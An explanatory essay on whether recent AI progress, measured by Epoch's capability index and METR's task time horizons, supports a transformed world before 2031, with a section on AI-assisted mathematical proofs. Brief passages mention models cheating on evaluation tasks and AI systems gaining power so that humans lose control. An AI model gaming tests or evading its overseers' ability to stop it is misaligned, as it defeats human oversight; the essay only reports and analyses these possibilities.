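# The pace of AI progress as a reason to expect a transformed world before 2031

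## The argument from recent pace to a transformed world before 2031

Artificial intelligence systems have improved quickly since 2023, and several research groups measure how quickly. Some forecasters extend these measurements and conclude that AI will break the ordinary course of history before the end of 2030, an event many people call a singularity. That conclusion also depends on why AI has improved, whether those causes will last, whether AI will speed up AI research, and how fast the effects would spread through the economy and government. Researchers who agree on one of these points often disagree on another.

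### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The capabilities of frontier models (the most capable AI models existing at a given date) have risen at a rate that researchers can measure.
2. The causes of that rise will last until 2030.
3. The trend, extended to 2030, reaches AI that can do most cognitive work, above all AI research.
4. AI of that kind speeds up its own improvement.
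5. The result changes the world within the time left.

December 2026 to the end of 2030 is about 49 months. A change that takes ten years to spread through the economy would therefore come too late to support the argument, however large it was.

Few people now dispute that AI capabilities have risen, though there is disagreement about what tests of those capabilities measure. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the best models' success rate on hour-long software tasks below 5% in late 2023 and above 40% by 2025.

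Premise 2 is about causes, and forecasters attach different dates to it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) looks back at the case Todd made in March 2025 for a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. He mainly argued that four drivers would keep working through 2028: pretraining (learning from very large bodies of data), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), giving models more computing time per question, and better software for running models as agents. He says all four have worked so far. A forecast for the end of 2030 needs them, or replacements, to work for two years longer than he claimed. The expert panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence treats the same premise as a condition. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel expects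 the next five years to surprise people as much as the last five did if the current pace holds. The panel also warned that using ever more data and computing power is running into limits on both.

The evidence on whether AI already speeds up its own improvement is new and mixed. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated very roughly that progress at the AI company Anthropic had doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar metric. On the last premise, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian digest of a Guardian article, reports that Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, expects real-world inertia to delay any society-wide change. His view is compatible with accepting everything up to premise 4.

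### Exponential and superexponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it takes the same time to double no matter how large it is. That time is called its doubling time. A quantity that starts at N₀ and doubles every D months equals N₀ × 2^(t/D) after t months.

Suppose a measure of AI capability stands at 1 in December 2026 and doubles every 12 months. It reaches 16 in December 2030. Growth is superexponential if the doubling time gets shorter. Now suppose the first doubling still takes 12 months, but each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before.

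| Value reached | Months needed, exponential | Months needed, superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 | 21 |
| 8 | 36 | 27.8 |
| 16 | 48 | 32.8 |
| 32 | 60 | 36.6 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 45.3 |
| about 1 million | 240 | 47.8 |
| infinity | never | 48 |

The superexponential doublings take 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on. This infinite series sums to 12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48 months, so the quantity mathematically becomes infinite in December 2030.

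The two curves are hard to tell apart in early data. After 24 months the exponential quantity has reached 4 and the superexponential one about 5.4, and the error in measurements of AI is often much larger than that difference. For example, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, revisits her forecast of the best model's time horizon at the end of 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The best model in January had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She guessed 24 because recent doublings looked faster. By early March a new model already measured about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide enough to fit several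 different curves.

Small differences in doubling time greatly change total growth over 49 months. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows 128-fold in that time, while one that doubles every four months grows almost 5,000-fold.

Most charts of AI progress use a logarithmic scale, which gives every doubling the same height. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, steeper if the doubling time is shorter, and superexponential growth curves upward. On an ordinary scale, any exponential curve looks flat for a long time and then suddenly steep, and the point where it seems to turn steep shifts later as the chart is extended. A steep curve on an ordinary scale is therefore not evidence that the growth rate has recently risen, which would appear as an upward bend on a logarithmic scale.

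There is a theoretical reason to expect such a bend in time horizons. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, reasoned in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that some AI system will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. If so, the time horizon must become infinite at some finite date, which cannot happen on an exponential curve. With the settings of the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, assuming a purely exponential trend delayed the forecast for the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. The group also listed forces that could bend the trend downward, including limits on chip production, investment and energy.

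An infinite time horizon means only that no task of the tested kind is too long for the AI to be the better choice. An AI with that property could still be slow, expensive or bad at everything outside the test.

### What people have meant by "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity can be a point at which a formula gives infinity, like December 2030 in the superexponential column. A physical quantity such as output or computing power cannot become infinite, so a curve fitted to it will stop fitting before that date. The singularity does not show how high the quantity will get before then.

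Writers on technology have mostly used "singularity" in a looser sense. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress, which seemed to them to approach "some essential singularity" after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and made the word popular. He described the singularity as a point where existing models of the world stop working, and thought that science-fiction writers had felt it first, as "an opaque wall across the future". In this sense the singularity is a limit on prediction, so anyone who uses the word this way and then describes the years after it in detail needs to explain how they can predict them.

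Runaway self-improvement is a different and older idea. Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) traces it to Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers. The classic statement is Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an article by the statistician I. J. Good that most writers date to 1965. In the passage that Vinge quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". This is the original form of premise 4. Vinge connected it to the limit on prediction, treating superhuman intelligence as the essential point and the failure of our models as its consequence.

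I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, basing this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. According to the AI Futures Project, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that AI would reach human level by 2029. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put the singularity in 2045.

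Good was wrong about when a sufficiently capable machine would exist, but his prediction of what it would do next remains untested. Vinge's range extends to the end of 2030, so the same 49 months will also show whether he was right. Kurzweil expected human-level AI before 2031, followed 16 years later by the singularity. He could therefore have answered yes or no if asked whether AI would transform the world before 2031, depending on what the questioner meant by "transform."

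### Three tests for a transformed world

"Transformed world" is just as loose unless somebody says how to check for it. It can mean at least three things.

A "transformed world" can mean one in which AI outperforms human experts at cognitive work. Researchers can test this by giving AI systems and leading professionals the same work across many fields and comparing the results. AI could have this ability while most offices carried on as before.

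A transformed world can mean explosive growth, in which world output grows about ten times faster than today. Economists often set the threshold at 30% a year. At that rate, an economy doubles in about two years and eight months, compared with about 23 years at 3%. National accounts would eventually show whether growth had reached that rate, although statisticians publish them late and revise them afterwards.

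A transformed world can also mean one in which humans have lost control over events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes six things people may mean by AI "timelines". One is a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Another is visible takeover, when AI systems are clearly in charge. A practical test of control is whether a government or company can order the most capable systems to stop and enforce the order. But nobody may run this test in time, and control could be gone for a while before anyone noticed.

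Nearly all the milestones in current forecasts belong to the first of these tests, expert-level AI, though some are more demanding than others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do almost everything a person can. It has no agreed threshold, and the AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term. Antena 3 reports that Henry Papadatos, who directs the French organisation SaferAI, thinks the term made sense when AI systems only played chess or Go but means less now that they are fairly general. Wording alone can move an AGI forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by the AI Futures Project, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations.

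The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is a narrower milestone than expert-level AI in general, since a SAR need not be any good at law or medicine. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) place it roughly at the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. The group's 2025 definition also allows the SAR only 1% of the company's computing power for research judgement and 5% for coding. The SAR matters to the argument because it would start the process described in premise 4 in earnest.

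Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it passes the test of expert-level AI. In a thought experiment from the AI Futures Project, a TED-AI given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States today. This describes a capability, so a laboratory might have a TED-AI while people still held nearly all of those jobs. The definition does not cover physical work.

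Predicting TED-AI is therefore not the same as predicting 30% growth, and neither is the same as predicting that humans lose control. Humans might even lose control before growth reaches 30%, if a few very capable systems gained power before the wider economy had made much use of them.

### Which premises each conclusion needs

The argument for expert-level AI before 2031 needs only the first three premises. Lifland and colleagues make a version of this argument for the SAR. They extended the recent rate of progress in a straight line, assumed that automation would not speed it up further, and still found that a SAR would likely arrive by the end of 2027. But they also believe that AI already accounts for much of the recent rate, so their extrapolation includes some of the self-improvement in premise 4.

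Explosive growth requires premise 5, because firms would have to use the new capability and build the factories, power plants and machines that go with it. Loss of control depends much less on AI spreading through the economy. It requires very capable systems, and people who either give those systems access and authority or fail to stop them from taking them.

Premises 2 and 4 can partly substitute for each other. The older causes of progress would have to last only until 2028 if AI research began to run largely by itself then, but for the whole 49 months if self-improvement turns out to be weak. Some critics of the intelligence explosion take roughly the second view. As Mother Jones describes their position, AI may surpass human abilities in many fields and have large effects without such an explosion, and the money and computing power behind recent gains may not keep growing.

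A conclusion is more probable when it depends on fewer premises. Muehlhauser (2012), in a survey chapter on the intelligence explosion, warned that a story with many probable steps can be improbable as a whole. If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true, assuming that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is 33%. For the first three alone, it is 51%. The 80% is only an illustration, and with 90% for each premise, the chance that all five are true would be 59%.

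## What benchmark scores show about each year's progress

Most of the evidence that AI capabilities have risen comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark can measure progress over only part of the period since 2023, because models soon go from failing almost all of its tasks to passing almost all of them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. Researchers can use it to compare GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, with models from late 2026 that were tested on different benchmarks.

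### Why scores trace an S-curve

A benchmark mixes easier tasks with harder ones. A weak model fails nearly all of them, and its successors can improve for some time while still scoring close to zero. Scores climb steeply once models reach the difficulty of most of the tasks, then flatten when only the hardest remain. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them.

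Benchmark scores can rise from low to high within months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models had trouble beating Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, but within six months won more than 90% of runs at its base difficulty. The models became good enough to beat the game, but they may not have improved any faster in those six months than before. Their win rate also does not measure how well they would do at a harder setting, let alone at other work.

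Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ECI describes the S-curve with a logistic function:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The steeper the slope, the fewer extra points of capability a model needs to go from a low score to a high one. Epoch's examples are ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 extra points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

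With these values, a model at 162 should score about 97% on ARC-AGI and a model at 174 almost 100%. On WeirdML, the same models should score about 79% and 91%. The gap is smaller on ARC-AGI because the weaker model can already solve nearly all the puzzles, so someone who followed only that benchmark would wrongly conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

### How the ECI puts different tests on one scale

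Epoch estimates the difficulty of benchmarks and the capability of models together, because neither is known beforehand. Suppose model A scores 80% on an old test and 30% on a new one, while model B scores 60% on the new test and never took the old one. A's scores show that the new test is harder. B did better than A on the new test, so B is probably more capable and would probably have scored above 80% on the old one.

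Epoch's statistical model applies this reasoning at once to all the AI models and all the benchmarks, which number 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. It estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. The technique, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where students may sit exams of unequal difficulty. Epoch developed its version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which it wrote with Google DeepMind researchers and with funding from that company.

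The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so an upward trend over time is a finding rather than an assumption. A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores, adjusted to put benchmarks on a common range, lie between 10% and 90%. Meeting this condition gets harder as frontier models saturate older benchmarks, so the index needs a steady supply of difficult new ones.

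The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding ten points to every capability and difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged. So would doubling all the distances and halving all the slopes. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. One ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so a model at 174 is not 38% more capable than one at 126.

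A fixed gain in ECI points multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, where the odds are the expected score divided by the expected shortfall from 100%. A gain of 14 points multiplies the odds by about 19 on ARC-AGI and by about three on WeirdML. When ECI scores rise in a straight line over time, the odds therefore grow exponentially on every benchmark, at a different rate for each. But a researcher could have chosen another scale on which the same history curved upward or downward. The ECI can show whether the pace has changed relative to its own past, but not whether capability "really" grows exponentially.

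### The record since GPT-4

The table combines Epoch AI's list of record-setting models with its November score for the newest one. Some results in the last column come from systems other than the leading model.

| Date | Leading model | ECI | Gain since previous row | Something AI could newly do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | | Solve most grade-school word problems |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 16.5 | Solve four of six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad |
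| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 12.4 | Complete over 40% of software tasks that take a person an hour |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | about 19 | Prove the Riemann Hypothesis with a mathematician |

GPT-4 still led at the end of 2023. The best model of April 2024, a new version of GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 1.4 points higher, so the top score on the index barely rose for 13 months. Most of the 16.5 points in the second row came in the last eight months of 2024.

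Epoch AI tested whether the pace had changed by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best fit put the breakpoint around April 2024, and Epoch estimated gains of about 8 points a year before it and about 15 after, an increase of nearly 90%. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, starting in October 2024. Epoch noted that the acceleration it found roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more reinforcement learning at the leading companies.

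The estimated slope before the break is less reliable than the slope after it. To estimate it, Epoch AI extended its data back to December 2021, but it urges caution about scores from before 2023. Even GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, which is wider than a year's progress at the older rate. The test also assumes a single break, and Epoch acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

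Epoch has also split the record by type of model. Since September 2024 the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, against 6 for the best models without reasoning. This suggests that much of the acceleration came from a switch to a faster-improving kind of model, which can raise the growth rate once without raising it again every year. Later data fit this reading. A December 2025 copy of Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gives 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18. The rate Epoch calculated from data running into summer 2026 is 14, which shows no second acceleration.

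The newest scores are above that line. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were tied for first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above Astra. Extending the line of 14 points a year to that date gives about 168, so Fable 5.2 arrived roughly five months early. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the jump notable but point out that it is one data point.

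According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI later in November. A fluke at one company is a less likely explanation when two companies reach the same score. However, two models from the same month cannot establish a new slope, because that requires scores spread over time.

Progress also appeared to be accelerating in spring. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview looked well ahead of trend on Anthropic's version of the index, while outside estimates put it about on trend on Epoch's. In June the next model to set a record on Epoch's index, Claude Fable 5, scored within a point of the trend line.

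### Errors in the scores

Epoch recalculates every score whenever it adds models and benchmarks, so a model's ECI can change after its release. Lee's early breakdown in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166, and by November its score was 169. Three points equal about 11 weeks of progress at the recent rate. Epoch had meanwhile switched to a statistical method that gives better-justified intervals, but Bogaart and colleagues say this changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

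The new method also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. Astra had a 99% chance of being ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 but only a 72% chance of being ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Rankings near the top of the index are often that uncertain.

A single number also averages over different abilities. Lee calculated separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below Fable 5.1's 167. A different mix of benchmarks could have changed which model came first. Todd's best guess was that Epoch's version of the index in spring depended more on mathematics at the high end, while Anthropic's depended more on coding and work by autonomous agents. Both versions also barely measure some useful qualities. For example, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*,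 found that most users disliked GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved extremely hard problems but often misjudged what they wanted.

Some benchmarks are faulty. Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October, verified one, graded three as flawed and found too little information to judge the other four. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in late November that some of the benchmarks with severe problems are in common use.

Faulty questions distort estimates of a model's capability more as scores rise. Suppose a benchmark with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope has wrong answers in its key for 5% of its questions. A model that solves half the questions correctly scores 47.5%, and the formula places it half a point too low. A model that solves all of them scores 95%, and the formula places it at about 159, far below the current record, however capable it is. Other benchmarks in the index would offset part of this error, but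 on this benchmark alone, progress would seem to have ended. A model could pass 95% only by reproducing the errors in the key, for example after seeing the questions and their answers during training.

### Mathematics from word problems to the Riemann Hypothesis

Measures of progress in mathematics depend less on the design of tests, because others can check whether a proof is valid. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 correctly answered 92% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren.

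The next year's advance was much larger. A Google DeepMind system built around a program called AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 '100년 난제' 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) reports that it solved four of the six problems, including one that only five of 609 contestants solved. AlphaProof worked in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. DeepMind trained it by trial and reward on about 80 million mathematical statements, and during the contest it generated and solved millions of variations on each problem. In 2025 DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning model, solved five of the six problems and reached gold-medal level.

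Olympiad problems have known solutions, but AI has also been tested on research problems. In November 2025 a team that included Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, published results from AlphaEvolve on 67 of them. AlphaEvolve has a language model write many possible solutions as computer code, keeps the best tenth, and uses them to produce the next batch, over tens of thousands of rounds. It matched the best known answer on most of the problems and improved on it for some. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* covers another early case, in which the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt said that GPT-5 had solved an open problem in algebraic geometry without human help, though peer review was still pending.

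That same November, Kyu-Hwan Lee, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, told Dong-A Ilbo that AI was at about the level of a clever graduate student and might reach that of a postdoctoral researcher within a few years. Ten months later, AI companies were claiming results on some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

The first concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can break down, meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that in September 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers showing such a breakdown in certain fluid equations under a smooth outside force. On the same day OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved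 a version of the Navier–Stokes problem with an outside force. The two groups then quarrelled over credit. OpenAI announced its own result, so it remains a claim until outside mathematicians confirm the proof. In November Hindustan Times still counted the Poincaré conjecture as the only solved problem among the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes.

OpenAI followed in October with hundreds of solutions to open problems and partial progress on others. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* warned in November that confirming the solutions could take some time. Until they are confirmed, the number of solutions is a poor measure of progress, because it is unclear how many are correct or how many attempts failed.

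The Riemann Hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero), which govern how prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that all the zeros, apart from a well-understood set, have a real part of exactly one half. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a proof that he said he had found with Claude. It builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, which used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he replaced this technique with a series of transformations and that Claude determined how many the proof needed. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet an expert in them.

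He published the argument only in Lean, as about 17 million lines of code. A machine-generated written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he considered unreadable. Before anyone outside had finished checking the code, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told the New York Times that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" it was right.

Lean can check that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but people must check that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis. Volunteers did both within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that his final theorem matches Mathlib's statement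 exactly. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted an exported copy of the proof. Two of those programs come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false argument, provided that standard set theory is sound.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a log of the checks. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that he found that all 175,187 modules passed and that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden extra assumption. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) adds that some procedures were still running on 22 November, including a recheck of the full export with Lean's standard kernel, but the communities' statement a day earlier had already listed that kernel among the successful checkers. The discrepancy matters little for the verdict,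 because several independent programs had accepted the full export by then.

The proof's scope and significance are less certain. Alpöge also claimed the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but the checks confirm it only for the Dirichlet L-functions, an important family, and not for broader classes of functions. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Acceptance will be easier if people can follow the argument. Mowshowitz reports that by late November Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo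 had circulated a draft explanation. Mowshowitz also lists a newer claim from Anthropic, a proof that VP is not equal to VNP. This is an algebraic relative of the question whether P equals NP, which the proof would leave open. A link in his weekly roundup is much weaker evidence than the checks the Riemann proof received.

The Riemann proof is strong evidence that AI can now contribute decisive steps to research at the highest level, since the proof can be checked without trusting Anthropic. It is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone. Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach over about six weeks, and his announcement did not specify which version of Claude he used. As menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out, his account describes a research collaboration and gives no procedure that others could repeat. Famous proofs also come without a count of the problems on which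 the same method failed, which even a flawed benchmark provides.

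## How long a task AI can finish, and how fast that length has grown

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. It is easier to interpret than an ECI score, which has no natural unit, so a reader cannot tell from a score of 174 what work a model can do. The time horizon applies only to tasks like those in METR's collection.

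A model with a two-hour horizon usually takes much less than two hours to finish a task that takes a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a suite of tasks. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. Each task has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which every repair exposes another fault.

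METR then pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone needed while checking the task for faults.

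Each AI model works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its steps. METR runs the model six times on every task and looks for runs in which it got a good score by cheating. It then fits a logistic curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as Epoch's, but Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from AI models' scores, while METR measures difficulty by human working time.

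Suppose that a model attempts four tasks, six times each.

| Human time | Successful runs out of six | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 | 84% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 64% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 36% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 16% |

The best fit has h = 2 hours and β = 0.56, so the model's 50% horizon is two hours, although it never attempted a two-hour task. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so β × log₂(h/t) must equal ln 4, or about 1.39, which makes t about 22 minutes.

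Real models show gaps of this size. On METR's original suite, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

### The series since GPT-4

METR has used three suites of tasks. The original, TH1, had 170 tasks, 14 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR (2026) replaced it in January with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks, 31 of them that long. The January values cover models up to Claude Opus 4.5. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the later value for Claude Opus 4.6. In November METR published the third suite, an update with longer tasks. The table's figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information.

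| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Suite and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | TH1.1, January 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours | TH1.1, January 2026 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | TH1.1, January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | TH1.1, January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | TH1.1, January 2026 |
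| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours | TH1.1, after the March correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | 16 hours or more | | TH1.1, May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | TH1.1, cheating counted as failure |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | | November 2026 update |

The horizon has grown far more than measurement error could explain. The upper end of GPT-4's interval is seven minutes, and the lower end of Opus 4.6's is five hours. But models with similar horizons are hard to rank. The intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, for example, overlap from 2.8 to 8 hours. METR also warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. In May the list had no values for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

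Revisions have changed the estimated growth rate as well as the horizons of individual models. When METR moved to the TH1.1 task suite, the horizon for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 2.3 hours to 3.6. The increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 26-fold on the old suite and 61-fold on the new one. METR changed its testing software at the same time, but this explains little of the difference. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with one program and 119 with the other. METR attributes the revisions mainly to the different tasks and to chance variation between runs.

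The March correction affected Opus 4.6 most visibly. Aigazine reported that the model's first published estimate was 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. The later estimate is 12 hours, which is 17% lower. METR's January estimates, and the doubling times it calculated from them, predate this correction.

### Why published doubling times differ

METR found in its original March 2025 analysis that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are as short as three months. The last row of this table comes from Faisal's account of the November update, and the other rows come from METR's January revision.

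| Period covered | Suite | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | TH1 | 196 days | 162–223 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | TH1 | 165 days | 129–211 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 107–161 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | TH1 | 109 days | | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days | | 17-fold |
| Recent models | November 2026 | about 3.6 months | | 10-fold |

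The doubling time changes by about a fifth depending on the task suite, and by more depending on the starting date. METR did not retest the oldest models on TH1.1. When it combined those models' old values with the new TH1.1 values, the doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days.

The measured doubling time depends on the starting date, because horizons barely grew for more than a year after GPT-4. On the TH1.1 tasks, GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, only half a doubling above GPT-4's. Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes 18 months later. The horizon doubled every five months if measured from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, but about every three months if measured from GPT-4o. The top ECI score was also nearly flat over the 13 or 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the pause probably wasn't an accident of METR's tasks.

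Analysts noticed the acceleration before METR revised its suite. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. By February 2026 Aigazine was reporting 123 days. The often-repeated figure of "about four months" fits this later estimate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes it to METR's original plot, but METR's figure then was seven months.

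Measuring growth over a long period uses more models but assumes that the growth rate stayed constant. A shorter period can reveal a change of pace, but one unusual model near either end can shift the result. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 were released just under a year apart, and the central estimates of their time horizons imply a doubling every 97 days. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of its interval, the doubling time was 149 days, and if it was at the top, 57 days.

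Part of the fast growth in 2024 may also come from measuring tasks by how long they take humans. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of a task's human length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

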